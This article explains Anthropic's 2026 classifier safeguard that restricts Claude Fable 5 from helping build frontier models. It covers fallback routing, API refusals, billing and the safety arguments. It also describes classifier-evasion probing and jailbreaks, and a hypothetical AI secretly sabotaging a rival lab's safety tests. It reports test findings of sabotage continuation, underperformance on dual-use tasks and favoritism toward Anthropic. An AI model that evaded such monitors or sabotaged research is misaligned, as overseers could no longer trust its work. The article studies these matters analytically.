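# Restricting AI help with frontier model development, alongside biological and cyber misuse classifiers

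## What is a restricted use, and what does the frontier-development category cover?

A restricted use of an AI model is a kind of task that the model's developer blocks, redirects to another model or reserves for vetted users, even though many of the people who ask for it mean no harm. Restrictions usually cover biology, chemistry and computer security, where the same answer can help a researcher or an attacker. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic added a less familiar subject. Its new large language model (LLM), Claude Fable 5, came with automated checks that restrict help with building frontier LLMs, which are models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Anthropic calls this its safeguard for frontier LLM development, shortened here to the frontier-development safeguard. Most of the public information about it comes from Anthropic's own documents, and the rest from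 outside reporting and commentary.

### Rules, training and classifiers

Anthropic limits the use of its models through written rules, refusals it trains into the models, and separate programs that can override the models.

The written rules consist of a Usage Policy, which lists prohibited uses and sets conditions for high-risk ones, and Terms of Service, which forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 refers to both. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic can enforce these rules only after it notices a breach, so a customer who expects to go unnoticed has little to lose by breaking them.

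A model can also decline a request by itself. After the first long phase of training, Anthropic trains its models to act as an assistant that behaves in line with a document it calls Claude's constitution, and the models learn to refuse some harmful requests in the process. The tendency to refuse is then part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and is hard to remove cleanly. To measure dangerous abilities, Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the harmlessness safeguards. Even that version of Fable 5 showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of biology tasks that were harmful or dual-use (serving both legitimate and harmful ends). But a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, can still get a model to give an answer that its training was meant to prevent.

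A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks what goes into and comes out of the main model and can stop a response, whatever the main model would have answered. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-step check for Claude Opus 5, a model that Anthropic released later in 2026. A small probe examines the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model, trained as a judge, examines the input and output of anything the probe flags. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so material the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

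Because the classifier is separate, Anthropic can change it without retraining the main model, as it did for Fable's biology checks in August 2026. The separation also produces odd mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" shortly after the launch triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. A legitimate request that a classifier flags in error is called a false positive. When another, usually less capable model answers the blocked request, that is called a fallback. Users of Anthropic's apps get a fallback by default, but developers who use the programming interface have to set one up.

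### One model, two configurations

Classifiers of this kind allowed Anthropic to release one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is available to the general public with the new classifiers on, while Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights, is available to vetted partners with some of them off.

In April 2026, two months before the launch, Anthropic gave a predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and maintainers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The company judged that the model offered malicious actors substantial uplift, meaning ability beyond what they could gain from other sources such as a search engine. It said it hoped to release models of that strength to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards were robust enough by June. But a classifier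 strict enough to stop an attacker also stops a security engineer who needs the same exploit to test a defence. Anthropic therefore offers the second configuration to users it has checked in some other way.

On tasks such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw), Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but performed only about as well as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers caught the tasks and Opus 4.8 answered them. When Anthropic ran cyber evaluations with this fallback disabled, so that flagged requests got no answer, Fable 5 made no progress. Those evaluations did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Outside the restricted subjects, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are nearly indistinguishable, and by Anthropic's early count, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved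 no fallback.

Mythos 5 still has limits. Glasswing partners received it with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned the reverse for selected biology researchers, lifting the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeping the cybersecurity ones. Programmes that lift restrictions for vetted users are called trusted access, and the launch post describes plans for them only in cybersecurity and biology.

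Anthropic has kept the split between Fable and Mythos through two updates. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), published on November 9, again describes one underlying model and says that organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, primarily in those two fields.

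### The four areas

The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier model development. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

| Area | What Anthropic restricts | Example request |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive techniques, such as building exploits, malware or attack tools | "Write a working exploit for this flaw in a web server." |
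| Biology and chemistry | A large share of dual-use research, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | "Design a molecule that binds to this protein, for a new medicine." |
| Distillation | Attempts to extract the model's abilities or its reasoning | "Repeat your reasoning word for word." |
| Frontier model development | A narrow set of engineering tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure and chip design | "Design the software that spreads the training of our new language model over 10,000 chips." |

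The distillation request is based on an example in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The other three illustrate tasks that the company names. A classifier may let any of these requests through, since its result depends on the whole conversation.

All four requests could come from someone with a respectable purpose, and the one about a new medicine most likely would. Anthropic deliberately made the biology restriction broad so that it could release the model sooner, and it concedes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. By contrast, Anthropic describes the frontier-development safeguard as a narrow measure that should leave the vast majority of AI development and research unaffected. That description states what the company intends and doesn't include an error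 rate.

Public lists of the restricted areas differ. Anthropic's launch post and Axios' news report *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) both cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but not frontier model development. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, includes frontier model development but omits distillation. The launch post probably leaves out frontier model development because it lists the subjects on which Opus 4.8 takes over. On launch day, the frontier-development safeguard instead limited the model's effectiveness on such requests without telling the user, according to the original system card text quoted in Willison's *10th June 2026* (2026). Anthropic changed it to a visible fallback within days.

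Claude Opus 5.5, a later and cheaper model that Anthropic released in September 2026, has classifiers for frontier model development similar to Fable's. Requests they flag go to Opus 5, which has none for this category. Anthropic says it sets safeguards according to each model's capabilities, which would explain why Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 differ.

### What building a frontier model involves

Understanding the restricted engineering tasks requires some idea of how a company produces a language model. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to make the model useful.

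Most of the computation usually goes into pretraining. The training program feeds the model an enormous body of text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It minimizes the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it. Each term in this average is large when the model confidently predicted the wrong token and close to zero when it confidently predicted the right one.

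A pretraining pipeline collects text, cleans it and delivers it to the computers that do the training. For Fable 5, Anthropic used pages gathered by its own web crawler, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, then removed duplicates and filtered the material. Post-training follows, and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Pretraining is such a large undertaking that a company's schedule depends on it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that when Anthropic decided to delay its next model, it moved pretraining from November to January.

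Some rough arithmetic shows why the work needs special infrastructure. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Suppose, with round numbers that describe no particular product, that a model has one trillion weights and the text runs to ten trillion tokens. Training then takes

6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

An accelerator is a chip built to do very many multiplications at once; the best known are the graphics processors that Nvidia sells for AI. One accelerator that can in theory perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice achieves 40% of that, would need about 4,750 years to do the job. With 20,000 of them working together perfectly, it would take about 87 days.

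Distributed training is the engineering that makes so many chips work as one machine. The weights in this example would not fit in a single accelerator's memory, so engineers have to divide the model as well as the text among the chips. The chips must constantly exchange results, and one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others. A design that runs well on 8 chips may spend most of its time on communication when it runs on 20,000.

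Kernels are the small programs that run directly on an accelerator and carry out basic steps such as multiplying two tables of numbers. With a poor kernel, the chip often sits idle until data arrives. If better kernels raised the 40% in the example to 50%, the same run would take 69 days instead of 87. Each type of chip needs its own kernels. Established types come with large libraries of them, but a company that trains on an unusual chip must write many of its own. Anthropic lists accelerator design and kernel development for certain non-standard chips among the tasks that may trigger a fallback on Fable 5 and 5.1.

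With Fable 5.2, Anthropic also began to restrict this kind of help through training. It limited the model's gains in optimizing kernels and improving language model architecture, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas and that related abilities, such as programming, did not suffer. Because this limit is in the weights, it applies to both Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 and doesn't depend on a classifier. The same article mentions blocks for cybersecurity and biology but none for frontier model development, so it is unclear whether the frontier-development classifier still runs on the newest version.

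### Harm through another developer's model

In cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic fears that a user might do harm with the answer, such as using an exploit to break into a hospital's network or releasing a pathogen. Faster training software harms nobody in that way. The person asking for it may be an engineer at a law-abiding company who uses it to train a language model, as the request suggests.

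The harm that concerns Anthropic is indirect. Fable would have to speed up the engineer's work meaningfully, and the employer would have to finish a powerful model sooner as a result. That model would have to pose similar dangers to Anthropic's own models and be released with weaker safeguards. Only then could someone misuse it, or the model itself cause damage. This is called acceleration risk, the danger that a developer speeds up others who build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic states the concern in general terms and adds that it remains uncertain how severe the risk is.

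Distillation comes closest to this pattern, because its danger also lies in a second model that someone may release without safeguards. A distiller trains that model on Fable's outputs to copy abilities Fable already has. But an engineer who gets Fable's help with a training system need not train the new model on any of Fable's outputs, and that model could in principle end up stronger than Fable.

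The indirect route to harm also limits what a classifier can detect. It can infer a good deal about the possible damage from a request for malware, but almost nothing from a request for distributed training software, because the danger depends on how capable the finished model is and how carefully its owner protects it, neither of which is settled when the engineer asks. The classifier can recognize the subject and little more. A company developing a frontier model is also by definition a possible rival, so the restriction serves Anthropic's commercial interest whether or not it reduces any risk. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that the motive may be a mixture of competition and safety, and considers it legitimate either way.

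## What happens when a request is flagged as frontier model development?

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5.1 to design software to train a new language model across 10,000 chips, and the classifier flags the request. The next step depends on whether the request came through one of Anthropic's own apps or through the application programming interface (API), which connects other companies' software to Claude.

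### In the apps

Automatic switching is on by default on the web, in the mobile and desktop apps, and in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The app runs the flagged request again on an Opus model in the same conversation. The engineer sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Anthropic expects Opus to give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that Fable's classifiers block.

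The app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation, even for unrelated questions, unless the engineer selects Fable again. The original request is still part of the conversation after the engineer switches back, so the classifiers may flag it a second time. Anthropic suggests editing that message before trying again.

Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either reword it for Fable or send it unchanged to a less capable model. Opus has its own safety checks, and if they also block the request, the user can only reword it. Anthropic offers trusted access for cybersecurity and biology, but its help pages list no such programme for frontier model development, only a feedback button for reporting mistaken blocks.

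### Flags on text the user did not type

The classifiers check everything the model reads, so an engineer can trigger this category without asking about model training. For example, someone might ask Claude Code to correct the instructions in a software project that also contains code for distributed training. Once Claude opens that code, the classifiers check it too. They may still let the request through, since the code is only one part of the conversation.

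When a request is flagged as frontier model development, the API returns a category and a short explanation, but none of the fields that Anthropic documents identifies the passage that triggered the flag. An engineer who suspects a particular file can start a new conversation without it and see whether the request is still flagged.

Agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, are probably the most exposed to refusals because they open many files and web pages that nobody has checked beforehand. An agent may also start subagents to handle parts of the job, and each of them can trigger a refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers, explains that in Claude Code only the subagent that triggers the refusal moves to Opus. The rest of the session continues on Fable, so two models of different strength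 may work on the same task.

### The refusal in the API

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes the format of a refusal. The server returns HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, with the `stop_reason` field set to "refusal" and a category field set to "frontier_llm". If the classifier stopped the request before the model produced any output, the content is empty. The response also includes a human-readable explanation, but Anthropic sometimes changes the wording and advises developers not to build software that depends on it.

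A company that monitors its software by counting errors will miss refusals, because they return a success code. Anthropic recommends counting refusals separately. In batch processing, where a developer submits many requests to run together, a refused request has the result "succeeded".

Anthropic uses five named categories:

| Category | What it covers | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
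| `cyber` | Possible cyber harm, such as malware or exploits | No |
| `bio` | Possible biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Possible help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the Usage Policy | No |

The category field can also be empty if a refusal fits none of the five categories. Anthropic's description of `frontier_llm` refers to its commercial terms, which restrict the development of competing models, and does not mention the acceleration risk cited in the system card. Anthropic also warns developers that harmless machine learning work can trigger the category.

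This category did not exist at launch. Bricken and colleagues listed only `cyber`, `bio` and `reasoning_extraction`, presumably because the first version of the frontier-development safeguard worked without notifying anyone. A day later, Anthropic announced the visible fallback and told Fortune (2026) that the API would return a reason for each refusal.

### Fallback and later turns

Sending the refused request to the same model again usually produces another refusal, so the developer has to send it to a different model to get an answer. Anthropic's server can resend the request, Anthropic's code libraries can resend it from the developer's side, or the developer can write their own code to do it.

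The server-side method takes the least work. The developer sets `fallbacks` to "default", and the server chooses the model that Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal. A developer who wants more control can instead list up to three permitted models, which the server tries in order. Every request needs this setting, including those from subagents, because it can't be set for a whole account.

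A successful fallback looks much like an ordinary answer. It includes the name of the model that produced it, a marker where one model took over from the other, and a record of every attempt. The classifier can also stop Fable partway through an answer. If the developer receives answers as the model writes them, the second model continues from the text already sent. Otherwise, the server drops the unfinished text and the second model starts over. If the second model is overloaded, the developer receives the refusal, with the name of a model to try directly.

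For about an hour after a fallback, the server sends further requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, as long as they include the `fallbacks` setting. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and says it avoids paying on every turn for an attempt that would predictably fail. The server recognizes the conversation by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the earlier text. It stores the hash and the model's name, but not the messages themselves. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so Fable may still receive a later request.

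Sticky routing can also distort measurements. The later answers contain no handover marker, because no model refused on those turns. A research team that tests Fable on machine learning tasks and looks only for the marker would record some of Opus's answers as Fable's. The field with the answering model's name and the record of attempts both correctly show which model answered.

### Who pays for a refusal

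As of September 2026, when a request is refused before any output, Anthropic charges for it only if the refusal falls under biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction. The charge is the normal rate of the model that ran the request. Refusals at that stage are free if their category is cyber or general, or if they have no category. If the refusal comes after the model has begun to answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the output so far, whatever the category. An answer from a second model costs extra, at that model's rate.

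In June, Bricken and colleagues wrote that customers would not be charged for the input if a classifier blocked a request before any output. Anthropic now charges for it and says this is to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. Someone looking for wording that gets past a classifier may send thousands of variants, and most of these would be free if Anthropic didn't charge for blocked requests.

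Customers also pay the charge when the classifier flags their requests by mistake. Anthropic says it therefore limits the charge to categories with few false positives, and that the list may change as it continues to measure false positives. It gives no figures with this explanation. Its developer documentation refers to low volumes of false positives, while its help pages refer to the lowest rates. If few customers work on anything close to frontier model development, the volume could be low even if a large share of the flags were wrong.

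For a short request, the amount is tiny. The documentation includes an example of a refusal with 412 input tokens and no output. Its category is `cyber`, so it would cost nothing. If the same request fell under `frontier_llm`, Fable 5's list price of $10 per million input tokens, which comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the launch post of June 2026, would give

412 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00412,

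or about four tenths of a cent. At that price, 100,000 failed attempts would cost $412, which is unlikely to deter a company that can afford to train a frontier model. A single refusal in a conversation of 200,000 tokens, which a large software project can easily fill, would cost $2 at the full rate. The charge is therefore a weak obstacle to short probing requests, and it weighs more on customers who work with long documents or large amounts of code, including those whom the classifier flags in error.

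When a request switches models, Anthropic refunds the extra cost of caching the conversation again. A cache is a temporary store that saves the model from processing the same text again on every turn, and the second model has to build its own. According to Bricken and colleagues, storing text costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, depending on how long the cache lasts, while reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price. After a fallback, Anthropic bills the second model's input as if it were already in the cache. The server and the code libraries apply this credit automatically, but developers who write their own retry have to claim it. Batch requests don't qualify.

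### Which models carry the safeguard

Anthropic's developer documentation lists six models whose classifiers can refuse a request. It gives the five categories for the group as a whole, but not every model has a classifier for each one. Opus 5 is on the list but has no classifier for frontier model development.

| Model | Classifier for frontier model development | Model that answers after a flag |
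|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Yes | An Opus model, not currently specified |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | No | None needed |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Haiku 5.5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are smaller, cheaper models that Anthropic released in September and October 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes both models' biology safeguards in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub but doesn't mention a classifier for frontier model development. The summaries condense much longer system cards, so the omission is only weak evidence that the models lack one.

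Anthropic sets safeguards according to what each model can do. It considers Haiku 5.5 much less capable than Opus 5.5 of accelerating AI research, which makes a classifier on Haiku 5.5 less likely. The case is less clear for Sonnet 5.5, which scores 167.93 on Anthropic's capability index, against 169.12 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic rates Sonnet 5.5's ability to do AI research autonomously as broadly similar to that of Opus 5.5 or lower. If Sonnet 5.5 has no such classifier, an engineer whose request Opus 5.5 refuses might get comparable help from a cheaper model.

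In late November 2026, the list in the developer documentation did not yet include Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show whether the classifier still runs on that model.

It is also unclear which model now answers flagged requests in place of Fable 5 and 5.1. In the revised system card of June 2026, Anthropic wrote that flagged requests in its apps would go to the most recent Opus model, then Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 now lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, but doesn't specify which Opus model is the fallback for frontier model development.

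The newest of them, Opus 5.5, would be an odd choice because it has a similar classifier and might flag the request again. Opus 5 seems more likely, since it lacks that classifier and already answers requests that Opus 5.5 flags in this category, although Anthropic may have kept Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't publish its default routing for each model, but a developer who uses the "default" setting can check the model name in the response to see which one answered.

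## Why would a developer refuse to help others build frontier models?

Anthropic's API documentation ties the `frontier_llm` category to the commercial terms that restrict competing models. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic gives a safety argument instead and refers readers to a passage on "acceleration dynamics" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every few months to assess the dangers of all its models together. The two documents combined yield an argument with three premises:

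1. Frontier models now speed up the work of building new frontier models.
2. A developer that lets others use its model for this work may hasten the arrival of other models that are just as dangerous but have weaker safeguards.
3. If only a contract forbids such use, the developers most willing to break the contract still benefit from it.

Anthropic concludes that it should block this help with a classifier as well as forbidding it in its terms.

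### How much models speed up the work

Most of the evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code produced per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of that year. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

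Anthropic gives a more cautious estimate in the system card, where it writes that AI assistance speeds up its work meaningfully but falls well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Most of the gain is in carrying out engineering work, with less in research judgment. The restricted tasks, such as building pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure, are largely engineering, so the classifier covers the kind of work where Anthropic sees the most benefit.

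Anthropic also tests its models on small tasks of this type. One test is to speed up the training of a small language model. Across roughly 30 trials, Mythos 5 made the training about 70 times faster on average. Anthropic equates a speed-up of just over four times with four to eight hours of human work. In a kernel optimization test, Mythos 5 reached a speed-up of 431 times, and Anthropic equates 300 times with 40 hours of human work. These are self-contained problems with a clear measure of success. Building a system that trains a model on 20,000 chips is much messier, and high scores on the small problems don't show how much Mythos 5 would help with it.

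METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the acceleration argument doesn't depend on full automation, because a model that saves a rival's engineers a fifth of their time may matter even if it can't replace any of them.

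In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's discussion of automated research in the February Risk Report and found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also gave little weight to Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at answering such questions accurately. That is a reason to distrust precise estimates of the speed-up, whether high or low.

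By August, Anthropic considered the effect stronger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company's August Risk Report described AI as making its internal AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as very low. Mowshowitz, in his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the August rating was low and that Anthropic expressed less confidence in it than before. The premise that models speed up model building is therefore the best supported of the three, although the evidence is about one company that knows its own model unusually well, and a rival might gain more or less.

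### Who gets the help

In February, Anthropic named several ways it might speed up other developers. They could distil its models, obtain leaked trade secrets, or study the models to work out how Anthropic had improved them. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the industry, and its large orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more.

This list did not include a rival's engineers using Claude to write their training software. The passage Anthropic cites as the motivation for its safeguard therefore describes the harm but not the means of causing it that the safeguard is supposed to block. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic expected major technology companies, including some other frontier developers, to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

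In the August report, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now lists the use of Claude for AI development, in breach of its terms, among the ways it accelerates other developers. He adds that Anthropic also accelerates competitors by pulling ahead, because they push harder when they fall behind, and he sees a large effect of this kind on OpenAI.

The claim about weaker safeguards has less support. Anthropic wrote only that other developers might build similarly risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Neither of the passages that set out the argument names a developer or compares anyone's safeguards with Anthropic's. The classifier also blocks the same request however careful the laboratory making it is. Concern about careless developers justifies refusing careful ones only if Anthropic has no practical way to tell them apart. It can't do so from a prompt, but it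 already vets organizations for access to restricted biology and cybersecurity work, and could in principle examine how an AI developer protects its models.

A contract that forbids using Claude to build frontier models can put companies that obey it at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies each need twelve months to build a new model, and Claude would let them work 20% faster and finish in ten. If Anthropic's terms forbid this use and only one company obeys, the company that breaks the terms finishes two months earlier. A classifier that blocked this use at both companies would remove that advantage.

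This explains why Anthropic would want more than a contract, but it assumes that the ban is worth enforcing. It also relies on an unstated assumption that a company that breaks Anthropic's terms is more likely to protect its models badly. That is plausible, because a company that ignores one inconvenient restraint may ignore others. But a company could break the terms and guard its model well, or obey them and release a dangerous model without adequate tests.

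### Anthropic's doubts about acceleration

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion still depends on whether faster AI development is harmful. In February, Anthropic wrote that the answer was not obvious and listed reasons on both sides in a footnote.

Faster AI development may raise risk because it shortens the period in which researchers can study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous. It also leaves developers less time to improve their safety practices through trial and error, and the rest of the world less time to understand, adapt to and regulate AI.

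But acceleration may also lower risk. It could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It could also make developers more likely to build highly advanced AI with methods like today's, which Anthropic says tend to avoid the kind of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. And highly advanced AI might arrive before computing hardware becomes very plentiful. Anthropic fears that such plentiful hardware would allow even sharper acceleration and worsen imbalances of power.

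All of these reasons concern the pace of AI development as a whole, but the safeguard can slow only other developers, if it slows anyone. This matters most for the argument about time. If Anthropic has the most capable models and keeps working at the same speed, restricting others does little to delay the first dangerous system, so regulators gain little time to prepare for it. The restrictions could still reduce the number of companies that have such a system at a given date, which would help if some of those companies were careless.

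The point about democracies supports a narrower restriction than the one Anthropic chose. It is a reason to slow developers in authoritarian states, but slowing American or allied companies could shrink the democracies' lead. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson used this kind of reasoning in June, saying that the United States and its allies have an edge in advanced chips and in the software that runs them efficiently. The safeguards were meant to stop adversaries from using Claude to erode that edge, for example by optimizing their own chips. This explains the restriction on kernels for certain non-standard chips well, but it is a poor explanation for refusing an American company that wants to train a model on Nvidia hardware.

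Anthropic's public position has changed since February. In the system card, Anthropic still treated the severity of the risk as uncertain, but around the same time it went further in a report on AI systems that help build their successors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that slowing the technology, if it could be done effectively, "would likely be a good thing". Mowshowitz's review of the August Risk Report covers the ways Anthropic speeds up others but doesn't mention the footnote's arguments, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic still holds them.

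Anthropic has not fully applied this conclusion to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was not broadly slowing its development. In February, Anthropic had found that the risks from its models were low, but it called acceleration a caveat to that finding and said it was difficult to analyse. It still judged its continued work worthwhile for society, because a leading position allowed it to do several potentially beneficial things.

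### A misaligned model in another laboratory

The system card's second safety reason for not letting other developers use Fable to build frontier models is the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. If a rival used Fable to write the tests for its next model and Fable deliberately weakened them, the rival might release a dangerous model believing it was safe.

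Anthropic calls this pathway "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers" and thinks that most of the risk lies with frontier model developers, because sabotaged research there could do the most damage later. The concern is that Fable might secretly do the work badly, whereas the acceleration argument assumes that it does the work well. The argument also applies to careful developers, whose safety research is especially worth protecting.

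Anthropic considers such sabotage unlikely. Its tests found no sign that Mythos 5 consistently pursues goals of this kind, although the company thinks occasional attempts are plausible in unusual circumstances. The evidence for how the model would behave at another AI company is limited to a few assessments that Anthropic describes as very lightweight. In some of them, Claude models expressed a more positive view of Anthropic than of its competitors, but they did not work against the competitors.

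However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 continued sabotage already under way more often than earlier models did. The testers gave it the beginning of a task in which it appeared to have already taken steps to compromise research. Anthropic doesn't regard this as actively dangerous, because the testers wrote those steps and the model didn't choose them. It also concedes that it can monitor Claude much less closely at other companies than at its own.

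The frontier-development safeguard reduces the risk of sabotage to a limited extent, mainly by leading other frontier developers to stop relying on Claude for their research. Anthropic says the safeguard lowers their incentive to use Fable for significant research. An Opus model answers flagged requests instead, and it could also sabotage the work. Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment, so the replacement isn't clearly more trustworthy.

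Those developers will probably use something else. If they turn to another company's model, they take on that model's risk of sabotage. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 behaved better than models from other developers. If those results are right, the safeguard could reduce the risk from Claude while leaving the total risk unchanged or increasing it.

In June, Anthropic rated the overall risk of serious harm from misaligned Claude models as very low. Axios reports that it raised the rating to low in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That makes misalignment risk a somewhat stronger reason for the safeguard than it was when Fable came out, but still a weaker one than acceleration.

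### The charge of self-interest

An obvious objection is that Anthropic wants to hold back its competitors, and the company's own wording gives this some support. The system card calls the first version of the safeguard one of "our competitive use safeguards" in the heading of a section on its effects on the model's welfare. Anthropic's spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company would keep downgrading some requests partly because its terms prohibit using Claude to create competing systems, a prohibition the spokesperson described as standard in the industry. Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article puts the company's value at $965 billion and reports that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public earlier in June.

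A heading is weak evidence of motive, and a commercial motive would not make any of the premises false. For example, Claude speeds up engineering by the same amount whatever Anthropic's motive is. The objection about motive matters more where Anthropic asks others to trust its judgment. In particular, there is little public evidence that the developers who benefit from Claude's help would protect their models less well, or that refusing to help them lowers risk on balance. Anthropic gains from both conclusions, so it has a reason to accept them too easily.

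Mowshowitz considers the restriction legitimate whether the motive is competition or safety. That answers the complaint that Anthropic has no right to restrict this use, but it doesn't establish that the restriction makes anyone safer.

Anthropic could offer a more ambitious defence, because it links its commercial position to safety. In February, it argued that being a leading developer lets it work out practical safety methods that others can copy, and gives it credibility when it advises governments. If so, protecting its lead also serves safety. But this defence could justify almost any measure against a competitor. Anthropic says it doesn't want to preserve its position regardless of the consequences, but in that discussion it gives no rule for deciding when they would be too serious.

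The safeguard's design fits both motives. A purely commercial measure could have covered every competing model, as Anthropic's terms do, and refused the request outright in the apps. Anthropic restricted a narrower set of tasks, and an Opus model still gives the rival some help. But a measure aimed only at careless developers would probably let careful ones qualify for access. Anthropic has announced no way for them to do so, though offering one would be better evidence of its motives than another statement.

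### Howard's counter-proposal

In a post on X that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule. The lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while all other developers should be free to use it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing.

The two rules have very different effects. Suppose that a leading company is six months of work ahead of a rival, and that its model lets anyone who uses it for frontier development work 20% faster. The rival has no comparable model of its own. After 30 months, they would have made this much progress, measured in months of unassisted work from the leader's starting point:

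| Who uses the leading model for frontier work | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Only the leader (Anthropic's safeguard, if it works perfectly) | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Only the rival (Howard's rule) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Neither | 30 | 24 | 6 |

The table shows where Howard and Anthropic disagree. Anthropic's safeguard holds back the rival and leaves the most advanced developer's progress at 36, while Howard's rule slows the most advanced developer and lets the rival catch up. The numbers are invented, and real rivals have strong models of their own.

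Howard accepts that models speed up model building and applies this to Anthropic itself. If the danger is recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), the first place to look is the company with the best model. His rule also serves the time-related reasons in the February footnote better than Anthropic's rule does, because it slows whichever company is ahead.

The frontier would still advance, though probably more slowly, so his claim that it would not is too strong. The leader's researchers could continue without their best model, which is why the table gives them 30 months of progress and not zero. Once the rival caught up, it could use the leader's model to move ahead. It would then be the leader and have to stop using its own best model, so another company could overtake it in the same way.

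The drawback of Howard's rule is that it would bring more developers to the frontier, including any that protect their models badly. His quoted post doesn't answer the premise about weaker safeguards. Someone has reason to prefer his approach if they think the main danger is a race at the frontier, and Anthropic's if they worry more about the number of companies with dangerous models.

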